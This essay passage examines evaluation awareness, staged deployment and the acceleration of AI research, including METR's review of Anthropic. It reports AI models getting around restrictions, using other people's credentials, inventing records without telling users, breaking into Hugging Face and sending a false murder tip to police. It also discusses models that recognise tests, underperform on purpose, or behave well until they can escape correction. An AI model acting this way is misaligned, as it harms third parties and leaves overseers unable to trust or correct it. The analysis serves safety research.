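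In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped something the model did, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company has not reported whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has also acknowledged its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could do badly on purpose, for instance to reduce the monitoring it faces.

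Developers are trying to make tests harder to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. When the rate of a bad behaviour was going to change by at least half, this method predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a set of difficult prompts. But a replay contains only situations that people have already put a model in, so it would not include an agent's first real opportunity to escape correction. For tasks that involve software tools, developers also have to simulate what the tools return, and OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that inconsistencies in these simulations can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Newer models may also recognise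 tests that earlier models did not.

OpenAI has also used AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can find rare failures much sooner than random trials can. But a search that finds nothing can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it shows only that this searcher found no failure with the computing power it had.

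### Earning trust in stages

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to earn trust gradually, as driverless cars have. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast the cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data, but AlphaZero took hours and the cars took more than two decades. Safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same limit will apply wherever errors have serious consequences.

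OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods. They saw it do things that the existing tests had missed, such as getting around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI responded with a method similar to that of boiler inspectors. It withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones.

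But OpenAI published this account on 20 July, a week after its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test it ran without its monitors. Stages protect people only if everyone who runs the system keeps to them, and competition gives companies a reason not to. Regulators can take driverless cars off a freeway, but no regulator has similar power over most of a company's internal tests.

Staged deployment also works for Waymo's cars because they do not drive carefully in Phoenix in order to gain access to Los Angeles. An agent with a long-term goal that its developers would reject would have a reason to behave well at every stage until it had enough access to no longer need their approval. Its good record would earn it that access. There is no good evidence that any system of 2026 has carried out such a plan, but staged deployment could not rule one out without an independent way to check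 the agent's goals.

### Whether small failures give warning

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical attempt. But in a 2022 essay, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argued that researchers can still learn useful things beforehand by studying deception and resistance to correction in weaker systems, trying remedies and seeing which ones fail. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made a related criticism in his review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He thought much of their case depended on a sudden leap in capability, and that without one, people could learn from a series of intermediate systems and use each to help align the next.

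I find this reply the most persuasive. A system that resists correction only when it expects to succeed must judge its chances, and weaker systems will sometimes misjudge them. With thousands of copies at work, some should try too early and get caught. People would then get a warning from the systems' own mistakes, without having to construct a convincing test.

The warning still has to lead to the right repair. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, several flights had come back with scorched seals in their booster rockets. Managers came to treat the safe returns as evidence that the damage was acceptable. OpenAI had a similar warning in late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when one of its teams noticed a model reaching the internet. Engineers can also fix the visible problem without fixing its cause, since a model trained not to make clumsy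 attempts may learn to make only those they would miss.

Yudkowsky and Soares can also reply that a gradual rise in capability can still produce a sudden change in outcomes, just as water warms gradually but boils at a particular temperature. If resisting correction benefits a system only above some level of ability, the last system below that level may look much like the first one above it. Christiano's experiments would be most valuable if they showed *why* a remedy works, because an explanation can apply to untested cases even when a run of successes does not.

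### A problem like better batteries

The philosopher Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argues that people may reasonably proceed before they have solved the problem of control. He distinguishes unsolved problems that we can rationally expect to solve from those that we cannot. In 2015 the best electric car went 435 kilometres on a charge. Nobody could yet build one that went 600, but battery designers knew roughly where the improvement would come from. Nobody has a similar idea of how to bring a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the past. Agar thinks control is like the battery problem, because he expects the same progress that creates the problem to solve it.

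Agar's main reason is that agency comes in degrees. IBM's program Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could identify Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but could not have planned a trip there. Agar expects the first AI agents to be similarly clumsy, which would give their makers plenty of "do overs". If a cancer-research system formed the goal of giving people cancer, it would probably reveal this by advising its operators to smoke. Programmers could then "rewrite any offending lines of code". Agar grants that some risk of extinction would remain, but compares it to the slight risk of a heart attack on a morning jog, which the benefits of exercise outweigh.

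The agents of 2026 support part of this, since they make clumsy mistakes and people have caught and corrected many of them. But a trained model has no faulty line of code to rewrite, so developers retrain it and then have to test whether the fault is gone or has only stopped showing.

An AI system can also be clumsy at some tasks and skilled at others. Agar noticed that computers easily do some things people find hard and struggle with some things people find easy, and saw this as a protection because practical skills would arrive late. But a model that miscounts steaming coffee mugs may be very good at breaking into computers. If hacking is enough for it to escape human control, its poor counting doesn't protect anyone.

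The comparison with batteries fails when it comes to measurement. A designer who wants to know whether a battery lasts 600 kilometres can drive the car until it stops, and testing the battery doesn't change how it performs. Developers have no equivalent test of whether they can control a system more capable than any they have tested. They can reasonably expect to solve many of the problems on the way, as Agar says, but they might not be able to tell that they had failed to solve the last one.

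The fifth working assumption still holds for systems that people can retrain or switch off, although the lessons are less clear when models recognise tests. It fails for a system that can prevent its own correction and has bad enough goals. How much people learn before such a system exists depends on the time between generations. Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, so developers who build the next generation in less time than that would not be able to apply what such an incident teaches.

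## AI that does the research that improves AI

The time builders have between one generation of AI and the next has so far depended on how fast people can do research. The sixth working assumption is that humans will keep setting the pace, so they can always wait until they understand one system before building the next.

Ordinary technology has long used machines to make better machines. Around 1800 the London toolmaker Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut unusually accurate screws, which made it possible to build more accurate lathes. Intel's engineers laid out their first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors, largely by hand. Software running on earlier chips now lays out chips with tens of billions of transistors. But a faster chip mainly shortens the time engineers spend waiting for the software. They still need years to decide what the next chip should do, find out why the trial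 version doesn't work properly, and get a factory to make it.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German ciphers, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

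Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If the second machine takes a year to design, the third two years and the fourth four, each machine can be better than the one before without an explosion. An explosion depends on how quickly the improvements come and how large they are, and Good's argument doesn't establish either.

A simple model makes the difference clear. Let *I* be the capability of the best AI system, starting at 1, and suppose that the system does the research itself:

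d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*r*

The left side is how fast capability rises. The exponent *r* sets how strongly that speed depends on current capability. If *r* = 0.5, dividing by √*I* and integrating gives 2√*I* − 2 = *t*, so *I* = (1 + *t*/2)². If *r* = 1, growth is exponential and *I* = e^*t*. If *r* = 2, dividing by *I*² and integrating gives 1 − 1/*I* = *t*, so *I* = 1/(1 − *t*).

| Time *t* | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
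|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | no value |

With *r* = 0.5, each doubling of capability takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With *r* = 2, each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into one unit of time, and *I* has no finite value at *t* = 1. No real machine would become infinitely capable, because something the model leaves out, such as electricity or chips, would run short long before then. The curves in the table are still fairly close together at *t* = 0.5, so it would be hard to tell them apart early on.

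Two opposing effects determine *r*. More capable systems do more research, but the easy discoveries go first, so each further gain needs more research than the last. Suppose the amount of research grows as *I*^*a*, and the amount needed for each further percentage gain grows as *I*^*b*. Then

*r* = 1 + *a* − *b*

In the ordinary case, a fixed number of people do all the research, so *a* is zero and *r* cannot be more than 1 unless discoveries get easier. Once AI does the research, *a* is positive, and capability runs away if *a* is larger than *b*. The debate over an intelligence explosion is largely about whether *a* is larger than *b*.

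Other fields offer some evidence about *b*. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density had by then doubled about 21 times, a roughly two-million-fold increase. Since 2,000,000^0.2 is about 18, *b* for chips was roughly 0.2. Hiring that many more researchers is expensive for a company, but a *b* of 0.2 is small in this model. Research output that rose only as the fourth root of capability (*a* = 0.25) would overcome it. Chip density is not intelligence, so the figure doesn't transfer to AI, but it shows that ideas can get much harder to find without ruling out an explosion.

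### Chalmers and Thorstad

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument its most careful defence in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that human-level AI would lead to AI beyond that level, which would in turn lead to systems as far above the cleverest human as the cleverest human is above a mouse. The last step depends on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

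Chalmers knew that this could fail. A 10 percent gain in one generation might produce only a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, so that capability would level off about 21 percent above where it began. He thought the opposite more likely, because small differences in ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. But much of that difference came from the mathematics and electronics that other people had already worked out, since someone as clever as Turing in 1300 would not have invented the computer either.

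Chalmers also made his conclusion conditional on the absence of what he called defeaters, such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or machines not to continue the process. He allowed "soon" to mean within decades. His conclusion is therefore much weaker than Good's. Even with *r* = 0.5, capability eventually passes any level, so someone could accept all of Chalmers's premises and still expect no explosion.

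*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This would require growth to accelerate, or at least continue for a long time. Such growth is unusual, so Thorstad thinks the claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold back a whole process, and that chips and energy are limited. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess.

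The last objection depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings have risen by roughly equal amounts each time computing power has multiplied by a given factor, but every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. The same progress is therefore linear in rating points and exponential in odds, and nobody has shown which is the better measure of intelligence. This is also a problem for Chalmers, because "a proportionate increase" means little without a scale.

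Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts an explosion. That is a reason not to believe in one yet, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1. A company deciding how to prepare would still need some idea of how likely it is that *r* is 1 or higher.

### Where the time goes

Thorstad's point about slow steps has a standard formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, then

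overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, the team as a whole works 1.85 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the team would only double its pace. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported a real example on a small scale. Its system AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test programs, made one calculation used in training Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 percent.

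The formula gives a strong reason to expect slow growth while people still do some of the steps, and a reason to expect a change when they stop. If AI handles 90 percent of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, and at 99 percent, at most a hundredfold. At 100 percent, human labour no longer limits the speed-up, but the length of experiments and the number of chips available to run them still do.

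Narayanan and Kapoor mainly stress limits outside the laboratory. In their 2025 essay they argued that AI has to learn many valuable things from the world, and that medical trials or experiments on how organisations work cannot be rushed. They also doubted that more research means faster progress. The number of AI papers had been doubling in under two years, but researchers crowd around popular ideas, and for decades most neglected neural networks, which later became the most successful approach.

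The first of these limits slows AI progress much more in some fields than in others. An AI system testing a drug must wait to see whether patients recover, but it can often find out in seconds whether a program runs or an attack on a computer has succeeded. So AI could improve very quickly at programming and hacking while remaining slow to learn how to run a hospital. Programming and hacking are also the fields where fast progress would matter most for keeping AI under control.

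### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until recently this argument was mostly theoretical. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published the most detailed evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and surveys of employees. They also interviewed about 15 people.

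METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On the main public measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

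METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast.

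Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already given a staff survey little weight, partly because few people answered it and because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. Working faster also may not produce proportionally more value. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) points out that people given a fast tool take on extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing.

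Even if the employees were right, their answers would not contradict a doubling. By Amdahl's law, a company whose staff did half of the necessary work 12 times faster would progress less than twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, writing about Anthropic's code output, similarly argues that faster coding can raise total output only up to a limit if other work is a strict bottleneck. Kwa says others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind the estimate.

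Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. The worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about a company that chose what METR could publish.

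### A threshold and when Anthropic crossed it

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

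METR said that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

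On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because a company that waited for conclusive measurements would get them only after the acceleration had happened. The difference between 1.97 and "not yet by a factor of 2" is also far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A precaution that depends on such a narrow distinction can easily come a few months late, which is a long time at the current pace.

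### What the models still do badly

Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that could design and develop its own successor without people, and says the company has not reached that point.

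Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, has tested how far models are from replacing its own staff. In October it gave six models 11 tasks taken from its work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Epoch graded the models' work by the standards it applies to people, and chose real tasks because ordinary benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade.

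A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to identify the most important findings.

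They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That bias would matter a great deal in a closed loop, where models decide which results to build on. A system that overrates its own ideas could do more research every month but improve more slowly than expected from the amount of research. This bias would lower *a* in the model.

Epoch's results also raise a doubt about the measurements at Anthropic. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, yet they were 17 points apart on its real work. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the same index. So a doubling on the index need not mean a doubling in the ability to do research, and it could mean more as well as less. (Epoch's own work is also only partly like an AI company's. Much of it is writing and analysis for other people to read, whereas a company can often tell from a test score whether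 a new training method works.)

### Pace without an explosion

A doubling of pace is consistent with all three curves, not only the one for *r* = 2, because each gets steeper over time. For the pace to double, capability must quadruple if *r* = 0.5, double if *r* = 1, and rise by only 41 percent if *r* = 2. Working out *r* from METR's figures would require knowing how much more capable Anthropic's models became while the pace doubled, and no meaningful scale for capability exists. The growth model also assumes that nothing else changed, but other causes probably contributed a good deal in late 2025.

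The acceleration could also happen only once. A factory that replaces its hand tools with electric ones works faster from then on, but it doesn't keep speeding up. AI assistants might likewise double the pace of research, with no further speedup until they can take over the steps that people still do. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and it was not confident in its conclusion.

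thezvi is much more alarmed, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027. These dates deserve attention, not least because thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and found one. They still assume that the tasks AI cannot yet do will give way at the same rate as the tasks it has already learned. Epoch's tests suggest that choosing good ideas may be slower to learn than writing code, though they are too few to show a trend.

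For safety, the sixth working assumption requires people to have enough time to understand one system before the next arrives. It can fail without an explosion, because even growth that is slow by the model's standards could leave them too little time. According to The Indian Express, METR's report lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic had probably finished training another model before it noticed the false murder tip from July.

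AI might also help investigators, and if it sped up their work as much as it speeds up the building of models, they could be just as thorough in the shorter time available. But developers can check a gain in capability against a score, while there is no agreed test for what a model is really pursuing. The doubling METR found was in progress on well-specified tasks, and most questions about safety are not well specified.

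As of late 2026 the assumption still holds, though it has become harder to satisfy. People at Anthropic still choose what to try, and the company could decide not to start its next training run. The assumption would fail if a system did all of the research and its developers could no longer follow the work fast enough to see a reason to stop it. They might still be able to turn off the computers, but they would have to decide whether to do so without knowing what they had built. In the model, progress towards that point would run away only if less than a doubling of capability were enough to double the speed. Researchers outside the company cannot estimate how much capability that takes from the evidence Anthropic has allowed METR to publish.

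## What the answer implies for putting safe design first

Whether AI differs in kind from ordinary technology does not settle whether safe design should come before speed and price. The same working assumptions hold for an airliner as for a kettle, but the airliner's makers still put safety ahead of nearly everything else because one crash can kill hundreds of people. A difference in kind may also justify very little if nobody can yet do anything useful about it. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have differed in kind from every machine of 1965, but nobody knew how to build it, so a large safety programme that year would probably have produced little that engineers could use today.

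In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) identify distinctive features of a world with superintelligent AI and derive from them the considerations that deserve extra weight in policy. Someone could accept all of these considerations and still have to decide how much to spend on safe design.

### A test for priority

A precaution is worth taking if

probability of harm × share of harm averted × size of harm > cost

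The probability is the chance of the harm if nobody takes the precaution. The cost includes money and any benefits people lose by waiting.

Suppose a national power grid's control software has a 1 percent chance of causing a blackout that would cost $100 billion. An independent review would cost $100 million and prevent half of the expected harm. The expected saving is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $500 million, which is five times the cost of the review. Although the software breaks none of the working assumptions, the operators should clearly pay for the review before they switch the software on.

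Suppose that a mind more capable than its builders has a 10 percent chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than the world produces in a year, and that a research programme to make it safer would cost $1 billion. If nobody has a good idea where to begin, the programme might avert only a millionth of the harm. The expected saving is then 0.1 × 0.000001 × $100 trillion, or $10 million, and the programme is a waste of money despite the difference in kind. If it would avert 1 percent of the harm, the expected saving is $100 billion, a hundred times the cost. The programme breaks even if it averts one part in 10,000 of the harm, so the decision depends on whether the research would achieve even that much.

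A difference in kind matters here mainly because of timing. Safety work that begins after a system can stop people from correcting it may prevent no harm. Safe design for such a system therefore has to be finished before the system exists, however much or little people decide to spend on it.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor raised it in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Forecasters of extinction through AI have neither past cases nor a theory to work from, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the forecasters' estimates as feelings expressed as numbers. Nobody can check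 a forecaster's skill at predicting such rare events either, since a good record on elections is little evidence of it.

Forecasters disagree widely about the risk. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 percent. Months of argument between the groups hardly narrowed the gap.

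The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that the congressman Ro Khanna publicly asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his "P(doom)", meaning his probability of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of catastrophe, because the risk depends on how people build it. That is a good reason not to treat any one number as fixed, but anyone deciding on a precaution still has to estimate, at least roughly, how much it would reduce the risk.

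People can agree on cheap precautions without settling their dispute about how probable the harm is, but expensive precautions are harder to agree on. If $100 trillion is at stake, a $1 billion programme that averts 1 percent of the harm is worth its cost when the probability is above 0.1 percent, so the median expert and the median superforecaster could both support it. A slowdown that costs $1 trillion and averts half the harm is worth its cost only when the probability is above 2 percent, so the expert should favour it but the superforecaster should not.

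$100 trillion is surely far too low a value for human extinction, which is one weakness of this argument. At ten times that figure, the superforecaster would also favour the slowdown. If the value has no limit, any precaution with any chance of working passes the test, so it no longer helps anyone choose between precautions. The test is most useful where there is some evidence for the probability and the share of harm averted.

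The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a rule that can be applied without knowing the probabilities. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give a prophecy of doom more weight than a prophecy of bliss. He wrote that evolution can tolerate mistakes because it takes small steps, whereas technology takes a few enormous ones. Like Collingridge, he thought that people have more freedom to choose at the start of a development than later. He also argued that nobody is entitled to gamble humanity's existence for the sake of improvement, because humanity can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He added that it is unfair to mock prophets of doom when the disaster doesn't happen, because they may have helped to prevent it.

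The rule is attractive when only one of two choices could end in disaster, but it gives no guidance when both could. Bostrom has argued that both could in the case of superintelligence.

### How soon to build it

Bostrom ended the 2003 paper by recommending that people develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He expected somebody to build it sooner or later if it was feasible, so people would have to take the gamble at some point. He also expected other dangerous inventions, especially weapons based on advanced nanotechnology, which a superintelligence could help people survive. If superintelligence came first, people would face only its own risk, *s*. If nanotechnology came first, with a risk of *n*, they would face both:

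total risk = *n* + (1 − *n*) × *s*

With *s* at 20 percent and *n* at 5 percent, the total is 20 percent if superintelligence comes first and 24 percent if it comes second. But if people use the extra years to halve the risk from superintelligence, the second total falls to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5 percent, and waiting is safer. So "great care" and "as soon as possible" can conflict, and which should take priority depends on how quickly people learn to build superintelligence safely.

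In *Astronomical Waste*, another paper from 2003, Bostrom counted all the people who might ever live and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that standard, hurrying is justified only if it makes survival more likely.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive, and this changes the result a great deal. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if everyone died at the rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life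 expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which gives *x* < 97 percent

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

When Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research advances, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest during the pause because researchers can study the actual system. In the model, never launching is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research hardly reduces it.

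At the 97 percent limit, people would be accepting a 97 percent chance that everyone dies at once, because a 3 percent chance of living for 1,400 years would raise the average to 42. Most people would probably refuse, and Bostrom notes that few would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. His more elaborate models make some allowance for this reluctance. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is not the view he would endorse overall, but one element that a fuller view might include.

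A more practical difficulty is that in these models the catastrophe happens at launch. Researchers would have to study a finished superintelligence for months before launching it, and the incidents of July 2026 suggest that studying a system can already endanger outsiders. Stopping somewhat earlier would mean more deaths, by Bostrom's reckoning, but it would leave researchers with a system they could still contain.

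Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A badly designed pause could therefore increase the harm, in which case the share it averts, as used in the priority test, would be negative.

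### Protection beforehand and resilience afterwards

People may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive even if they cannot stop any of them. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), where they recommend speeding up technologies that reduce a risk relative to those that create it. A protective technology may make the dangerous one safer, as a cut-out switch does for a kettle. It may also defend people against the danger, as a vaccine does against a virus, or replace the dangerous technology, as solar panels can replace a coal-fired power station. This approach does not require an exact forecast of when the danger will arrive, but somebody must be able to tell which technologies are protective.

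With AI that is often hard, because one ability can serve both purposes. In late November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but that it worried cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. The discovery lets cryptographers replace a weak standard, but an attacker could also build on it, so the outcome depends on who gets it first.

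Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) is a reply to Thompson, who had argued that AI's unforeseen dangers might justify stopping companies from selling some products. They consider a government measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures, and they think more extraordinary measures need stronger justification.

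They compare such restrictions with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has required decades of diplomacy, an inspection agency and sometimes military force. Even that effort was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, since the main techniques are well known and the public can use models only a few months behind the best. If restrictions gain only those few months, governments should use the time to strengthen defences, for instance by fixing flaws in important software. They accept that testing models before release could help by giving defenders a head start.

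The case for resilience doesn't depend on anyone's probability of doom. Resilience would also help against a model that misbehaves on its own, because once defenders fix a flaw, neither humans nor AIs can exploit it. For example, Hugging Face itself contained the attack by OpenAI's models.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience is about misuse, in which people attack other people with tools of roughly similar strength. The argument is weaker for a system far more capable than anything the defenders have. Defenders can recover from an attack only if the attacker leaves them able to, so resilience cannot replace safe design for a system that could prevent its own correction. Resilience is probably among the best investments for the agents of 2026, which people can still stop.

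### What safe design would consist of

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between progress in making systems safe, the ability to evaluate their risks, and restraint in making them more capable. Restraint achieves little unless people use the time to make systems safer and get better at evaluating their risks. Several groups have proposed what people might build in that time.

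The most ambitious proposal, which David Dalrymple and colleagues described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), is to prove that a system is safe. This needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system will keep to the specification or puts a limit on the chance that it won't. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin lowers blood sugar, and the specification would give a safe range for it. The verifier would show that the pump's program keeps the patient inside that range.

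Finding such a proof may no longer be the hardest part, given what AI systems proved in 2026. But nobody has a world model that covers what a general assistant might do to a company, a marriage or an election, and nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that fits all three. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help write the world model, which people would then check, though the guarantee would be only as good as that check.

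Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, would remove the goals instead. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. One part would form theories about the world from data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability that reflects the actual uncertainty. It could estimate the chance that a new drug works without having any goal of making the drug succeed. People could also use it to check an ordinary AI agent. It would estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause harm, and a program would block the action if that chance was too high.

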